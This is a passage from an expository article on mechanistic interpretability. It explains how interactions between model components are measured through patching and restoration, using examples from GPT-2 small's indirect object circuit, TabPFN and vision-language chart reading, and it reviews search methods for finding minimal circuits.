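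*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* interprets the same kind of result differently. Restoring the full residual stream of TabPFN-2.5 recovered about 100% of the prediction at each of its 18 layers, which the paper considers consistent with a "highly distributed representation". The result is equally consistent with a representation confined to one place in each layer, because restoring the full stream restores that place too.

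Smaller restorations in the same model were more informative. In one task, the model had to predict a·b + c, and the corruption changed b. TabPFN processes the columns in blocks, so the study restored what feature attention wrote to one block at a time. In the first five layers, restoring b's block recovered more than 100%, restoring a's recovered about 55%, and restoring c's recovered almost nothing. Restoring the label's block, where the model forms its prediction, recovered little in the early layers and about 100% at the last layer.

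In a second task, the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. No single block had more than a negligible effect at any layer, which the study attributes to the need to combine all the columns before squaring. Because a single block is too small a unit for this task and a whole layer is too large, a researcher would have to restore groups of intermediate size and compare them with others of the same size to find out which blocks matter together.

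Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting which positions they patch. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches residual-stream states only at the last token before the model makes its choice, on the grounds that patching all positions would be uninformative.

### Splitting a joint effect into its parts

With more than two components, there is an interaction for every pair, every group of three, and so on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove how these add up. Their theorem concerns noising. Let L(C) be the score that the model loses when every component in the set C has its corrupted value in an otherwise clean run. Then

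L(C) = the sum of the separate losses + the sum of the cross-interactions of all subsets of C with two or more components

The cross-interaction of a pair is the joint loss minus the two separate ones:

xINT(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

For three components, the formula removes what the pairs and single components already account for:

xINT(A, B, D) = L(A, B, D) − L(A, B) − L(A, D) − L(B, D) + L(A) + L(B) + L(D)

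Larger sets follow the same alternating pattern, known as inclusion-exclusion. In the sum of all the terms, every run that corrupts some but not all of the components in C appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the run with all of C corrupted and the clean run are left, and their difference is L(C).

This argument holds for any quantity that has one value for each set of components, so the formula for noising also applies to restoration if L stands for the score gained instead of the score lost. For two states, the formula gives the four-run test.

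The signs need care, however. If A and B are the only components that affect the output, the same circuit has opposite interactions in the two experiments:

| Circuit | Gain from restoring A, B, both | Interaction | Loss from corrupting A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| A OR B | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |

In a larger network, the sizes can differ as well, because the other components are corrupted in one experiment and clean in the other.

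### When corrupting more heads does less harm

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the theorem to the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. They treated the 26 heads of the known circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another. The corrupted values again came from sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads corrupted | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
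| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting all the heads did less damage than corrupting only the circuit, both on average and for 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from unrounded values. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and corrupting them lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model toward the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the score by 1.08. Their contribution therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact.

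One can also read the four runs in the opposite direction, starting from the run with all heads corrupted. Restoring the circuit alone then gains 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24. Restoring the other heads alone loses 1.08, but restoring them after the circuit gains 1.44, so the interaction is now +2.52.

Corrupting the induction head L5H5 has an effect of 1.082, and corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 has an effect of 1.214. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so corrupting both has an effect of about 1.79, less than the sum of 2.30. L5H5 helps produce the signal that L8H6 passes on, so adding their separate effects counts some of the same damage twice. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with an earlier head that detects repetition or supports its detection.

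A positive value in a noising experiment can mean that two components back each other up. One backup head, L10H2, has a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model, and corrupting the three name movers raises this effect to 0.31.

In the Greater-Than task, the method also revealed that the second and third MLPs partly back each other up, which could not be seen from their single scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with their average over prompts whose first year ended in 01. The loss was 0.374 for the second MLP alone, 0.517 for the third alone, and 1.107 for both. The cross-interaction is +0.216, about a fifth of the joint loss. Earlier work had described the first few MLPs mainly as a chain in which each relies on those before it, but a chain would make the cross-interaction negative.

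But two components can have a positive cross-interaction without backing each other up. L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have a cross-interaction of +0.630, although neither performs the other's function. L10H7 pushes the model toward the wrong name and relies on L8H6 to do so. Corrupting L10H7 improves the score by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is corrupted. To interpret a cross-interaction, a researcher therefore also needs each component's separate effect, including whether it helps or harms.

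### Combining states from two different charts

In all these experiments, the restored states come from a single clean run. This may be why they fit together, and together they may already contain the answer. Niu and colleagues, whose legend experiment reset one group of states after restoring another, also tested whether a model can combine states that never occurred together.

They generated bar charts in groups of four, crossing two bar heights with two axis scales. The taller bar is one tick higher, and the larger scale doubles every number on the axis. Suppose that the bar is at 10 and the ticks are 5 apart:

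| Chart | Bar height | Axis scale | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | original | original | 10 |
| Geometry donor | one tick higher | original | 15 |
| Scale donor | original | doubled | 20 |
| Diagonal | one tick higher | doubled | 30 |

Niu and colleagues ran the model on the receiver and replaced its states at the target bar, at the axis, or at both. In the "joint-cross" condition, the bar states came from the geometry donor and the axis states from the scale donor. The correct reading of the combination is 30, which neither donor chart shows for this bar. In the "joint-coherent" condition, both sets of states came from the diagonal chart, where the correct reading is already 30.

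They used 500 groups of charts, all chosen from those where both models read all four charts correctly. Each group supplied four possible answers, and an intervention succeeded if the model gave the intended one the highest probability. These are the results for replacing the image states where they enter the language model:

| States replaced | Intended answer in the example | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
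|---|---|---|---|
| Bar only | 15 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Axis only | 20 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Both, from separate charts | 30 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| Both, from the diagonal chart | 30 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The later layers could evidently use a bar height from one run and an axis scale from another. The models also differed on a finer score, which measures how far the model's preference moved from the receiver's answer to the diagonal's. InternVL scored 0.977 in both joint conditions, while Qwen scored 0.867 when the states came from one chart and 0.803 when they came from two.

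Qwen may have scored lower because its vision encoder had already mixed information from different parts of the image. The states at the bar might then contain traces of the old axis scale, which would conflict with the new axis states.

The experiment doesn't measure an interaction as the four-run test defines it, because Niu and colleagues scored each single replacement by its own donor's answer and not by the diagonal's. Changing the height adds 5 to the reading and changing the scale adds 10, so a model that merely added the two changes would answer 25, which was not among the four candidates. The result therefore shows that both sets of states influenced the answer in the right direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model multiplied the new height by the new scale.

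The joint effects also declined in deeper layers of both models, and they did so earlier in Qwen. One would expect this if the information had by then moved from the image positions to other tokens.

### Too many subsets to test

A set of n states has 2ⁿ subsets. This is about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and about 10¹⁰¹ for the 336 hidden states in the Space Needle trace. Half of the subsets in the Space Needle trace contain the last layer's state at the last token, and restoring any of these recovers the total effect. A search for the smallest set that restores the answer would return that one state, so a researcher has to decide first which states the search may include.

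Testing only pairs is feasible. For 144 heads, computing every pairwise interaction on one prompt takes one corrupted run, 144 single restorations and 10,296 joint restorations. But if the answer needs three states at once, every single state and every pair will score zero.

Theoretical results suggest that no shortcut works in every case. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding a minimal set of neurons sufficient for a behavior is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This holds even for very simple neurons with few connections. But the proof concerns circuits with feedback loops, so it applies to transformers only by analogy. It also concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

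In practice, researchers use searches that may miss the best set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes one that starts with the whole network and removes each component if the remaining circuit still works without it. The search repeats this, because one removal can make another possible, and stops when a full pass removes nothing. For 144 heads, this takes at most 10,440 tests. A faster version removes components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. It needs about eight tests, but may keep many unnecessary heads.

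What such a search can find depends on whether it adds or removes states. Suppose the aim is a score of at least 0.9. In the first made-up pair, a search that starts with nothing and adds only states that score high alone would reject both A and B, because each scores 0.1. A search that starts with both would keep them, because removing either lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. In the second pair, the search that starts with both would discard one of the two states, as ACDC can with an OR gate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out this risk for methods that delete connections one by one.

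Another option is to test sets drawn from a shortlist. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with attention heads. One ranks the shortlisted heads by how much each recovers alone and tests the selected heads together only at the end. The other scores whole sets throughout, by what the model loses without them and regains with them, so interactions affect which heads it selects. According to the paper, the two methods differ in goal as well as search, so the comparison can't show that searching over sets is better in itself.

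Grouping components reduces the number of subsets most. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit belong to seven functional groups, which have only 128 subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that automated methods for finding components with similar functions could provide such groupings for other tasks. But a group can hide differences between its members. For example, L11H2, one of the eight backup name movers, lowers the model's performance by 0.36 when the name movers are intact and raises it by 0.24 when they are corrupted.
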